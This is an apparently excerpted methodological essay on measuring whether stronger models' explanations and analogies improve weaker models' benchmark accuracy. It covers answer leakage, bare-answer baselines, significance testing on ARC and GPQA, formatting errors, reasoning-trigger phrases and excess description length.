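Deleting stated answers also removes wrong ones, which can raise scores. In Pal and colleagues' medical test, QwQ-32B scored 22% with the 1.5B model's full reasoning and 30% after o4-mini removed the stated answers. If deletion has little effect on average, the harm from removing right answers and the benefit from removing wrong ones may be canceling out.

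A tester can also pass on only the beginning of the explainer's reasoning, as Saha and colleagues did with the first step of word problems. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *Reasoning that Travels*, dividing stronger models' reasoning into ten segments and giving weaker models more and more of it. On AIME problems, when the weaker models had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only once the supplied reasoning had stated the answer. When they could continue the reasoning themselves, 88.1% came before that point.

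The second figure probably includes problems that the weaker models could solve without help. But Cheng and colleagues also did an analysis restricted to problems that a model could not solve alone, and found 494 cases where it succeeded using a partial text that stopped before the answer appeared. About half of these texts supplied an approach and half supplied intermediate results. This is good evidence that partial reasoning can help without leaking the answer, provided the answerer has room to continue the reasoning.

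The beginning of a solution can still contain most of the answer. In logic puzzles whose answers have many parts, models that had to answer immediately did not succeed until, on average, 82.8% of the parts had appeared in the solution.

The last remedy is to keep all the explanations but score the leaking and non-leaking ones separately. Hase and colleagues compute the gain in each group and take the plain average:

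$$\text{adjusted gain} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer, and the gain is 30 points on those questions and 5 on the rest. The raw gain is 25 points, and the adjusted gain, which weights the two groups equally, is 17.5. The 5-point gain on questions without leakage is the most informative number, so it is better to report the gain for each group than only the average.

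This method works poorly when nearly all explanations leak the answer. At a leak rate of 97%, the remaining 3% of questions determine half of the score. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) raises a similar concern. The method also classifies some harmless explanations as leaking because of lucky guesses.

A tester who adapts the method to measure accuracy should also sort explanations by whether the reader can recover the explainer's answer, even if that answer is wrong. Sorting by the correct answer instead would count an explanation that openly states a wrong answer as non-leaking, which would lower the gain for the non-leaking group.

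### Predicting a model's answers

Leakage is also a problem in related experiments, where the reader uses an explanation to predict a model's answer. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked three models with seven or eight billion parameters questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. It saw the first question and the model's answer, with or without an explanation of that answer, but not the passage.

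The table shows how many percentage points chain-of-thought reasoning added to the share of exactly correct predictions. Bold marks predictions from a model's own reasoning.

| Source of the reasoning | Predicting Llama | Predicting Mistral | Predicting Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | **24.0** | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral | 19.0 | **18.4** | 21.8 |
| Qwen | 22.8 | 17.4 | **22.3** |

Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 on average. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the useful information is about the task and a smaller part is specific to the model. The table supports this, but the difference between 24.0 and 18.2 overstates the model-specific part, because predictions of Mistral's answers improved less whichever model's reasoning GPT-5-mini read. Comparing predictions of the same model's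 answers is fairer. Predictions of Llama's answers improved by 24.0 points with its own reasoning and by 20.9 with the others'. Across all three models, a model's own reasoning improved predictions by an average of only 2.0 points more than the others' did.

GPT-5-mini couldn't see the passage, so much of the benefit may come from facts that the reasoning repeats. An explanation written for one question can leak the answer to another. For example, a second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and GPT-5-mini at first predicted that the model would answer 1890. After reading in the reasoning that the passage doesn't mention such an office, it correctly predicted that the model would call the question unanswerable.

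Hong and Roth included a useful control for a different type of explanation. Quoting the sentence that had most influenced Llama's answer improved predictions by 16.9 points, while quoting a random sentence improved them by 4.5, so about a quarter of the gain did not depend on which sentence was quoted. They report no such control for the chain-of-thought reasoning.

They also did not score leaking and non-leaking explanations separately. They base their argument about leakage on a training experiment. A 3B model learned to imitate each larger model's answers, with or without also learning that model's reasoning. They then tested it on new questions with no explanation in the prompt that could leak the answer. Learning the reasoning improved the imitation of Llama by 15.3 points and of Mistral by 3.3. This suggests that the reasoning contains something worth learning, but it doesn't show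 how much of the original 24.0 points came from leakage.

None of these numbers measures whether anyone answered correctly. If a model wrongly believes that neutrons are lighter than electrons, an explanation that reveals this belief makes the model's answers easier to predict, but a reader who trusted the explanation would get more questions wrong.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), language models had to predict the output of text classifiers, such as the profession a classifier had assigned to a biography. The classifiers were wrong on half of the test items, so a model that always gave the correct label would have scored 50%. On several datasets, models without any explanation scored above 70%, which means that they made many of the same mistakes as the classifiers.

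Poché and colleagues also tried replacing the names of the professions with labels such as "Class_0", so that readers would have to use the explanations. An "explanation" that only revealed the hidden name, such as "surgeon", then beat every real method they compared it with. They recommend including a baseline that only leaks the answer in this way. In an analogy experiment, the concept name alone can serve as this baseline.

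### When copying the answer works as well

The bare-answer condition matters because anyone who can get an explanation from a stronger model can usually get its answer too. If the bare answer raises accuracy as much as the explanation does, copying could account for the whole gain.

To be worth more than the bare answer, the explanation has to help the answerer catch the explainer's mistakes. Let $p$ be the explainer's accuracy, $a$ the share of its right answers that the answerer accepts, and $r$ the share of its wrong answers that the answerer corrects. The answerer's accuracy is then $pa + (1-p)r$. Copying every answer gives $p$, so the explanation does better only if

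$$(1-p)\,r > p\,(1-a)$$

If the explainer is right 90% of the time and the answerer rejects 5% of its right answers, the answerer has to correct more than 45% of the wrong ones to be more accurate than the explainer. This becomes harder as the explainer improves. An explanation may still be useful if it can be reused for many questions, which avoids asking the explainer each time.

In the analogy experiment on ARC, copying GPT-4's answers would probably have scored higher than using its analogies, since GPT-4 itself was probably more accurate than any model that answered with them.

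How well weak models catch mistakes depends heavily on the subject. Roytburg and colleagues asked small models whether a stronger model's reasoning was correct, and averaged their success rates on correct and incorrect reasoning, so that guessing gives 50%. On mathematics, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini scored 79% when the errors were the stronger models' own and 87% when another model had inserted them. It could solve only 21% of the problems itself, so it could often check reasoning it could not have produced. On GPQA it scored 54% and 57% respectively, barely better than guessing. A model like this is unlikely to do better on GPQA with the stronger model's explanations than with its answers alone.

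## Sample size, chance scores and formatting errors

Even with the right comparison conditions, a gain means little if chance could have produced it or if the scoring missed some of the answers. Both are possible in the analogy experiment. Yuan and colleagues give percentages without error bars, so the first step is to convert them back into numbers of questions.

### From percentages to questions

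With 270 ARC questions, each is worth 0.37 percentage points. GPT-3.5's score of 84.44% with chain-of-thought prompting therefore corresponds to 228 correct answers, and its 85.56% with GPT-4's analogies corresponds to 231, a difference of three questions.

The 270 questions must be a selection, because the three parts of the Challenge Set have 1,119, 299 and 1,172 questions, according to *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026). Yuan and colleagues don't explain how they chose the 270.

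Of the 30 GPQA scores, 26 fit a total of 153 questions instead of the stated 448. For example, Gemini's zero-shot score of 41.18% is 63 right answers out of 153, and its 46.41% with GPT-4's analogies is 71. No number of right answers out of 448 gives 41.18%, since 184 gives 41.07% and 185 gives 41.29%. A percentage picked at random would match a multiple of 1/153 only about 1.5% of the time, so this many matches can't be a coincidence.

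The other four scores are within about 0.2 points of a multiple and may be typing errors. A total of 306 would also fit, but only if all 26 counts happened to be even. The paper doesn't mention using a subset of 153 questions, but the files released with it may show whether it did.

### Error bars and the paired test

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. Another sample would give a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures how different it is likely to be. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions, it is

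$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is about 2.6 points for an accuracy of 75% on 270 questions, and about 4 points for 42% on 153 questions. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. Gemini scored 46.4% on GPQA with GPT-4's analogies, so the interval runs from 38.5% to 54.3%. Its chain-of-thought score of 41.2% is well inside that range.

Comparing intervals like this is too pessimistic, because Gemini answered the same questions both times. A question that is hard with chain-of-thought prompting is usually hard with an analogy too, which cancels out much of the luck in the choice of questions. McNemar's test accounts for this pairing. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) call it the standard test for comparing two classifiers on the same data in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*.

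The test ignores every question that the answerer got right both times or wrong both times. Let $b$ be the number of answers that became right with the explanation and $c$ the number that became wrong. If the explanation made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time.

Gemini's net gain on GPQA was eight questions, which passes the significance test only if 16 or fewer answers switched between right and wrong. If 12 answers became right and 4 became wrong, $z$ is 2.0, which just passes. If 30 became right and 22 became wrong, $z$ is only 1.1.

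With so few changes, even this is slightly lenient. The exact version of the test, which *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains with a worked example, treats each change as a coin flip. Sixteen flips split 12 to 4 or more unevenly 7.7% of the time, so a gain of eight passes this version only with 12 or fewer changes. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a continuity correction, which subtracts one from the difference between $b$ and $c$ and gives the same limit.

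The table shows the simpler formula applied to GPT-4's analogies. It gives the gains over chain-of-thought prompting as numbers of questions. A few gains are approximate because the published score doesn't match a whole number of questions.

| Answerer | ARC gain | Passes if at most this many ARC answers changed | GPQA gain | Passes if at most this many GPQA answers changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
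| Gemini | 0 | – | 8 | 16 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3 | never passes | 3 | never passes |
| Llama3-8B | 5 | 5 | 3 | never passes |
| Mistral-7B | 10 | 26 | 5 | 5 |
| Vicuna-13B | 22 | 124 | 0 | – |
| Vicuna-7B | 3 | never passes | 14 | 50 |

A gain of three can't pass, because even three changes for the better and none for the worse give a $z$ of only 1.7.

Yuan and colleagues report neither $b$ nor $c$. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, give some idea of what to expect. They compared models' ordinary answers to a broad set of exam questions with answers averaged over four orders of the options. For six Llama models, their figures imply that 16% to 36% of answers switched between right and wrong. At those rates, 43 to 96 of the 270 ARC answers and 24 to 54 of the 153 GPQA answers would change.

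Neither Gemini's gain on GPQA nor Mistral-7B's gain on ARC would then pass, although these looked like two of the experiment's more persuasive results. Gemini may be steadier than the Llama models, but adding an analogy changes the prompt more than reordering the options does. The losses with Claude's and Mixtral's analogies are just as uncertain, since none exceeded 11 questions. Vicuna-13B's gain on ARC would pass at any of these rates, and Vicuna-7B's gain on GPQA would pass at most of them.

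The ten gains and two ties together are stronger evidence than any single gain. Ten independent results would all go in the same direction by chance only about 0.2% of the time. But these results aren't independent. The six answerers received the same questions and analogies, so a few lucky analogies could have helped all of them. Miller's solution is a clustered standard error, which treats related answers as a group. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered error was three times as large as the ordinary one. A researcher with the individual answers could calculate one here by grouping the answers that involve the same analogy.

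### How many questions to use

Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. For answers that are simply right or wrong, with the same questions in both conditions, it reduces to roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,d}{\delta^2}$$

where $d$ is the share of answers expected to change between right and wrong, and $\delta$ is the true gain. With $n$ questions, the test has an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual threshold. The table shows the smallest gain, in percentage points, that tests of different sizes can detect this reliably.

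| Questions | If 16% of answers change | If 30% of answers change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 153 (apparent GPQA total) | 9.1 | 12.4 |
| 198 (GPQA Diamond) | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| 270 (ARC selection) | 6.8 | 9.3 |
| 448 (full GPQA) | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| 1,172 (ARC Challenge test part) | 3.3 | 4.5 |

With 153 questions and 16% of answers changing, a true gain of five points would be statistically significant only about a third of the time. A measured gain would have to be at least 6.3 points to be significant, so any significant gain would exaggerate the true one. Card and colleagues warn about this effect in small tests generally.

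When more questions aren't available, averaging scores over several answers to each question can help researchers detect smaller gains. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also finds that averaging lets researchers detect differences several times smaller.

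Repeating questions doesn't help at temperature 0, which the analogy experiment used, because the answers hardly vary. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. At temperature 0, a model that gives the right option only slightly more probability than the others gets full credit, and a tiny change in the prompt can reduce that credit to zero. When the model answers without written reasoning, it is better to record the probability it gives to the right option. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can calculate the statistics from a table of results for individual questions.

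### Scores at or below chance

A model that guesses at random will usually score between 20% and 30% on 270 four-option questions, and between 18% and 32% on 153. Vicuna-7B's zero-shot score of 25.6% on the 270 ARC questions therefore looks like guessing. With chain-of-thought prompting, it scored 18.3% on the 153 GPQA questions. A model guessing at random would score that low only about once in thirty tries.

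A score below chance may be bad luck, but it can also occur because some of the model's replies contain no answer that the scoring can read. If Vicuna-7B was guessing and 27% of its replies were unreadable, it would score about 18.3%.

Published scores for the same models suggest that something went wrong. Zheng and colleagues tested two versions of Vicuna on ARC without worked examples. They took the letter from A to D that the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so every question had a readable answer.

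| Model | Yuan, zero-shot | Yuan, GPT-4 analogy | Zheng, zero-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 83.3 | 85.6 | 84.3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 37.8 | 63.8 | 62.9 (v1.3), 69.7 (v1.5) |
| Vicuna-7B | 25.6 | 35.6 | 53.5 (v1.3), 58.5 (v1.5) |

The two studies' scores for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 are within a point of each other, so Yuan and colleagues' selection of questions is probably not much harder than Zheng and colleagues' set. Mistral-7B's zero-shot score of 68.5% is also close to the 70.9% in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024). But both Vicuna models scored at least 25 points lower in Yuan and colleagues' test than in Zheng and colleagues'. Yuan and colleagues don't specify the Vicuna version, and an earlier one may have been weaker, but a difference this large is hard to explain that way.

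Formatting is a more likely explanation. The zero-shot prompt doesn't include an instruction to choose a letter, and the paper doesn't describe how the researchers extracted answers from the replies. Vicuna was also bad at following formats. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), researchers asked Vicuna-13B to compare pairs of chatbot answers in a fixed format. Its error rates ranged from 22.5% to 78.8%, and it often failed because it wrote an ordinary sentence instead.

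Reducing formatting errors can raise a model's score substantially even if its answers don't improve. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions, but 40% of its zero-shot replies are unreadable. It scores 36%. If a longer prompt reduces the unreadable replies to 5%, it scores 57%, a gain of 21 points, even if the explanation in the prompt didn't help it answer the questions.

Formatting errors could account for much of Vicuna-13B's improvement on ARC. With GPT-4's analogies it scored 63.8%, about what Zheng and colleagues measured for version 1.3 without any explanation. Even with analogies, Vicuna-7B scored 18 points below its published unaided score. Formatting may therefore best explain the same gains that are least likely to be due to chance.

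Newer models have the same problem. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, Manik and Wang (2026) tested Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning. On the GSM8K word problems, the program could not extract a final answer from between 96% and 98% of the model's replies. The model scored about 25% on ARC, but a limit of 256 tokens per reply probably cut off much of its reasoning, so this score is a poor measure of its knowledge of school science.

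Scoring errors can also make a model look better than it is. *Refiner* (2024) describes an ARC question whose correct answer was C. The model chose B and explained that "(C) 78°F is also unlikely". A scoring program that searched for the correct letter found it in that sentence and marked the reply correct. Explanations can make such errors more common if they lead the weaker model to write longer replies that discuss several options.

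The order of the answer options also affects accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues moved every correct answer to position A, a 30B Llama model's accuracy on the exam questions rose from 53.1% to 68.2%. It fell to 41.2% when they moved every correct answer to D. On ARC, averaging over four option orders raised accuracy by a mean of 5.7 points across 20 models, which is more than GPT-4's analogies added over chain-of-thought prompting for five of the six answerers. Manik and Wang found that the correct answer was A for all 500 questions they had selected from one benchmark, so they shuffled the options and ran the test again.

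A tester can guard against most of these errors by shuffling the options once, keeping that order throughout, and reporting the share of unreadable replies in each condition. Excluding unreadable replies is risky because the model may format its answers better on easy questions. Reading the probabilities the model assigns to the letters, or following each reply with a second request for the letter alone, is safer.

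### Where ARC and GPQA stand in late 2026

ARC was nearly solved by 2024. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) lists 96.0% for both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with chain-of-thought prompting, and 86.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. Small models have since come close to the larger models' score. In Manik and Wang's tests, Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B scored 94.5%, although it uses only 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters at a time. Gemma-4-E4B, with 4.5 billion effective parameters, scored 89.9%.

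If the explainer scores 96% and the answerer 90%, explanations that closed half of the six-point gap would add about eight right answers out of 270, which could easily be chance. An even smaller answerer leaves more room for improvement. Gemma-4-E2B, which has an effective size of 2.3 billion parameters, scored 72.7% with worked examples in its prompt. With a gap of over 20 points and all 1,172 test questions, an experiment on ARC could still detect a moderate gain.

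GPQA leaves a wider gap between the scores of some pairs of models. The best models score near the ceiling on its Diamond subset, while the small models that Zhang and colleagues used as answerers got fewer than half of those questions right unaided. The newest small models probably do much better, so a tester should measure both models' unaided scores first. The full set of 448 questions gives a more precise result than the 198 in Diamond.

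Both benchmarks have been public for years, so a model's training text may have included the test questions and their answers, a problem called contamination. A contaminated answerer may have memorized many answers, which leaves less for an explanation to improve. An explanation could also trigger a memorized answer, and the gain would look like better understanding. A contaminated explainer may pick the right option without being able to explain why it is right. Rewording the questions or changing their numbers can expose memorized answers.

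The best questions for a new experiment are those that neither model could have seen in training, that the explainer consistently answers correctly, and that the answerer usually gets wrong. New contest exams meet the first condition but are short, and on a 30-problem exam each problem accounts for 3.3 percentage points of the score.

Selecting questions that the answerer gets wrong can create a false gain. Suppose a model guesses on 100 four-option questions and a tester keeps the 75 it missed, so its starting score on these is zero. Adding an explanation changes the prompt, which may lead the model to guess again. It would then get about 19 of the 75 right even if the explanation were useless. To avoid this, the tester should use one set of runs to choose the questions and a new set to measure the baseline, ideally with a different prompt, such as the one with a blank explanation.

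## Whether the weaker model already had the ability

A gain can survive every check on wording, leakage and chance and still owe little to the stronger model. Yuan and colleagues also had the answerers write their own analogies for the ARC questions, with these results (accuracy in percent):

| Answerer | Chain-of-thought | Own analogy | GPT-4's analogy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 89.3 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
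| GPT-3.5 | 84.4 | 84.8 | 85.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 77.0 | 80.4 | 78.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.7 | 77.0 | 74.4 |
| Vicuna-13B | 55.6 | 55.9 | 63.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | 34.4 | 35.4 | 35.6 |

Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B did better with their own analogies than with GPT-4's. Across the six answering models, the average gain over chain-of-thought was 1.8 points with their own analogies and 2.7 with GPT-4's, but only 0.6 with Claude's or Mixtral's. GPT-4's lead comes from Vicuna-13B, and without that model the average gains are 2.1 points with their own analogies and 1.6 with GPT-4's.

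Mistral-7B leads by seven questions with its own analogies, and Llama3-8B leads by four, so chance could explain both leads. The table is weak evidence that a model's own analogies are better, but GPT-4's analogies had no clear advantage for five of the six answering models either.

This weakens the claim that GPT-4's knowledge reached the answerers. Yuan and colleagues write that GPT-4 could help weaker models learn new knowledge, and that models can "self-learn" new knowledge from their own analogies. But a model writing an analogy can draw only on its parameters and its prompt. It may work out a consequence it would otherwise have missed, but it can't learn a fact that neither contains. For those five answerers, the gain can be explained without a transfer of knowledge. A transfer may still have happened on some questions, if GPT-4's analogies fixed mistakes that the answerers' own analogies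 didn't. Comparing the answers to individual questions would show whether they did.

Vicuna-13B got about 21 more questions right with GPT-4's analogies than with its own. GPT-4 may have supplied facts that Vicuna-13B lacked, or Vicuna-13B may write poor analogies. The annotators rated only the explainers' analogies, so nobody knows how accurate the answerers' own analogies were. Vicuna-13B's much higher unaided score in Zheng and colleagues' test suggests that it already knew most of what it needed.

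GPT-4 and the human annotators chose the concept for each analogy, so a defender of the transfer claim can fairly object to calling the analogies self-generated. Deciding what a question is about may be the hardest step. But a concept's name helps only a model that already knows something about the concept, unless the name is one of the answer options. If the names produced the gain, GPT-4 mostly helped the answerers use their own knowledge. Having each answerer choose the concept as well would measure how much that help improved the answers.

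### Information, trigger or lasting transfer

An explanation can raise accuracy by supplying a fact or step that the answerer lacked, by triggering an ability that it already had (elicitation), or by producing lasting transfer. The three predict different results when a tester changes the explanation:

| Source of the gain | The answerer writes the explanation | The text is unrelated to the question | New questions, explanation removed |
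| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing information | Little or no gain | No gain | No gain |
| Triggered ability | Similar gain, if the answerer can write a usable text | Possibly a similar gain | No gain, unless something else triggers the ability |
| Lasting transfer | Depends on what was learned | Depends on what was learned | Gain remains |

Retesting the weaker model without the explanation shows only whether the improvement lasts. It can't show whether the explanation supplied new information or triggered an ability the model already had, because either kind of improvement normally ends when the explanation is removed. Saha and colleagues found some improvement on new, unexplained questions, but only while earlier explanations stayed in the prompt.

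The best test of whether the weaker model lacked information is to have it write its own explanation. If its answers don't improve, the result is hard to interpret, because a model might know that electrons are light and still write an analogy that covers only their orbits. Any improvement should also be compared with chain-of-thought, since writing an explanation gives the model extra text to reason in.

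### Models that write their own examples

In *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model solves problems better after writing its own worked examples. Their method, analogical prompting, uses a single prompt to tell the model to recall and solve a few related problems, then solve the original. One problem was to find the probability that both pilots get fish when the crew's meals are handed out at random. GPT-3.5 first wrote and solved three problems about drawing colored balls or marbles, then solved the pilots' problem correctly. The analogies here are similar problems, and nothing in the text compares a concept to something familiar.

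The table gives accuracy in percent. MATH is a set of high school competition problems, and the Codeforces problems come from a programming contest site.

| Prompt | GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | MATH, GPT-3.5 | Codeforces, GPT-3.5 | Codeforces, GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | 75.0 | 33.0 | 8 | 16 |
| Chain-of-thought | 75.8 | 33.9 | 9 | 16 |
| Fixed worked examples | 76.7 | 34.9 | 11 | 17 |
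| Own examples | 77.8 | 37.3 | 13 | 17 |
| Own tutorial and examples | – | – | 15 | 19 |

The tutorial comes closest to explaining a concept. The model names the core concepts in the problem and writes a short lesson on them before writing the examples. This added two points for each model on Codeforces.

GPT-3.5 rose from 8% to 15% when it used a tutorial and examples it had written itself, while GPT-4 scored 16% zero-shot. GPT-3.5 thus closed seven eighths of the gap between the two models without GPT-4's help, so closing most of the gap doesn't prove that the stronger model contributed anything. The same prompt raised GPT-4's score to 19%, so half of the original gap remained when both models used it.

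How much a model gains from writing its own examples depends on what it can already do. On GSM8K, the small OpenAI model text-curie-001 scored 2% both zero-shot and with its own examples. The somewhat better text-davinci-001 scored 9% with its own examples and 11% with similar solved problems from the dataset. The much stronger text-davinci-003 did better with its own examples, scoring 61% compared with 57% using the dataset's. Outside help benefits models most when they can't write good examples themselves, which may also be why Vicuna-13B gained so much more from GPT-4's analogies than from its own.

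### Random examples

If related examples help because they remind the model of a method, unrelated ones should help less. In *Relevant or Random*, Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024) tested this by changing a few words of the analogical prompt so that GPT-3.5 wrote different kinds of examples before solving each problem. They used three samples of 500 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, and five tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, such as sorting words and deducing the order of objects. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

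| Examples that the model wrote | GSM8K | MATH | BIG-Bench Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant to the problem | 71.5 | 33.3 | 63.2 |
| "N/A" (not applicable) to the problem | 75.5 | 36.1 | 61.9 |
| Random, same type of problem | 75.1 | 36.3 | 60.4 |
| Random, other types of problem | 76.3 | 34.1 | 56.4 |
| Random biology questions | 75.3 | 34.6 | 61.7 |

On both mathematics tests, every kind of irrelevant example led to better scores than the relevant ones. GPT-3.5 did better on grade-school arithmetic after explaining photosynthesis than after solving similar arithmetic problems. On BIG-Bench Hard, relevant examples led to the best average score.

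Qin and colleagues didn't test a prompt without examples, so their results can't show whether random examples help with mathematics. In Yasunaga and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 scored 75.8% on GSM8K and 33.9% on MATH with chain-of-thought alone, about the same as with random examples in Qin and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different samples of problems, but the random examples may have had almost no effect, and the relevant ones may have made the answers worse.

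The relevant examples probably did harm because they contained more mistakes. An example that resembles a hard problem tends to be hard too, so the model is more likely to get it wrong. Qin and colleagues checked 50 examples of each kind for MATH by hand and found that the model had solved 62% of the relevant examples correctly, 72% of the "N/A" ones and 86% of the random mathematics problems.

They then tested the effect of these mistakes directly. They took the examples out of GPT-3.5's replies, put them into its prompt as ready-made worked examples, and varied the answers. These are the accuracies on MATH, in percent:

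| Answers in the examples | Relevant | "N/A" | Random mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random numbers | 36.0 | 38.0 | 37.8 |
| GPT-3.5's own | 37.0 | 39.8 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4's, mostly correct | 44.4 | 41.2 | 40.0 |

Qin and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of the examples is the key factor, rather than their relevance. More accurate answers helped in every column, including all three on GSM8K. But once the answers were mostly correct, the relevant examples did best on MATH, by 3.2 and 4.4 points, so relevance seems to matter there too. On GSM8K it made no difference, with all three kinds scoring between 75.2% and 75.6%.

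The MATH results are also better evidence of transfer than anything in the ARC table. GPT-4's answers added 7.4 points when the examples were relevant and about one point when they weren't. If GPT-4 had only made the examples tidier, the gain should have been similar in all three columns. Its answers probably passed on something about how to solve that type of problem.

Relevant examples also gave two Llama models their lowest scores on GSM8K. Llama-3-8B scored 69.5% with relevant examples, 72.3% to 74.1% with the different kinds of irrelevant examples, and 76.8% with one fixed set of biology questions whose answers the researchers had checked.

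These findings apply only partly to analogies that explain a concept. A worked example, even one from biology, shows the model how to set out a question and reason to an answer, which an analogy doesn't do. A mathematics problem also usually states all the facts needed to solve it, whereas a science question may depend on a fact that the model lacks, and an unrelated text won't supply it. The finding about accuracy probably applies, because an analogy about a specialist concept is both more relevant to a hard question and easier to get wrong. Giving the model analogies written for other questions would show whether relevance matters for analogies too.

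### Phrases that trigger reasoning

Filler can raise accuracy on multiple-choice questions too. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) put rows of spaces, periods or other filler before the word "Answer:" in questions from ARC and other sets. A model with 1.7 billion parameters gained up to 12.4 points, while larger models gained much less. Better formatting can't explain this, because the researchers took the most probable option letter as the answer. But the 12.4 points are the best result from many combinations of character and length, so they overstate the gain from a filler chosen in advance. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports smaller gains from strings of slashes, at most 2.6 points on MATH-500 across six models.

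Filler can't replace a missing ability. On a multiplication test in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, a model with no worked examples in its prompt scored 0% both without filler and with every type of filler.

Words can have a much larger effect. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) studied base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't had the later training that turns them into assistants. Olmo-3-7B solved 42% of the MATH-500 problems, and 78% when the researchers started each of its answers with a period, a blank line and the word "Okay". A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 75%. The opening was the same for every problem, so it couldn't have supplied any mathematics.

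Longer answers explain only part of this. Starting with "Okay" did make the model write more, but other openings led to answers twice as long that scored lower than answers with no set opening. "Okay" kept its advantage when the researchers cut all answers to the same length, provided that length was about 1,000 tokens or more.

The researchers traced the effect to the training data, where "Okay" began 83% of the synthetic examples of reasoning. To test whether this association was the cause, they retrained the model from an earlier stage on edited data. In one experiment they replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", the name of a children's game, throughout the data for that stage. They then put one of two instructions in the prompt and measured accuracy on MATH-500:

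| Instruction | Original data | Edited data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Think step by step" | 12% | 15% |
| "Think duck duck goose" | 6% | 17% |

After the edit, the nonsense instruction worked about as well as the sensible one. The original phrase kept its effect, perhaps because the model had learned it before the edited stage. Both scores are far below 78% because the researchers trained these versions on less data and did not specify how the model's answers should begin.

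A similar edit, which replaced "okay" with "chicken" in the training data, turned "chicken" into a cue. When the researchers started the answers with "chicken", accuracy was 2.4% after training on the original data and 37.2% after training on the edited data.

A phrase can therefore trigger reasoning without giving the model any information. Parts of an explanation prompt could do the same, such as the remark in Yuan and colleagues' prompt that a teacher has explained the concepts. They may not, since the models that answered had already had assistant training and the effect varies by model. Wang, Dravid and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, and they expect the effect to be strongest in models trained on many synthetic examples of reasoning.

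Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of Olmo's answers nearly doubled its accuracy, but inserting it later lowered accuracy.

### Measuring elicitation in training

These comparisons show whether the model probably had the ability already, but they don't measure how much it had to learn. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on examples of a task. The idea is that a model needs little information to start using an ability it has, and much more to acquire one it lacks.

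Excess description length, or EDL, is

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i \; - \; n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, and $\ell_i$ is the surprise of the correct answer to example $i$, measured just before the model trains on that example. Surprise is $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so a probability of 1/4 gives 2 bits and 1/2 gives 1 bit. $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average surprise of the correct answers to new questions, measured after training.

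The sum is the number of bits needed to send the training answers to someone who has the questions and a copy of the model, and trains that copy in the same way as the answers arrive. The second term is the number of bits needed to send as many new answers using the finished model. The difference is an estimate of how much useful information the model gained from the examples.

Suppose two models each train on 100 four-option questions. Both start by guessing, with a surprise of 2 bits per question, and finish at 0.5 bits, which means they give the right answer a probability of about 71%.

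- The first model reaches 0.5 bits after a single example. Its total surprise is 2 + 99 × 0.5 = 51.5 bits, so its EDL is 51.5 − 50 = 1.5 bits.
- The second model improves evenly over all 100 examples, with an average surprise of 1.25 bits. Its total is 125 bits, so its EDL is 125 − 50 = 75 bits.

Both models improved by the same amount, but the second took in 50 times as much information. The improvement therefore looks like elicitation of an existing ability in the first model and teaching in the second.

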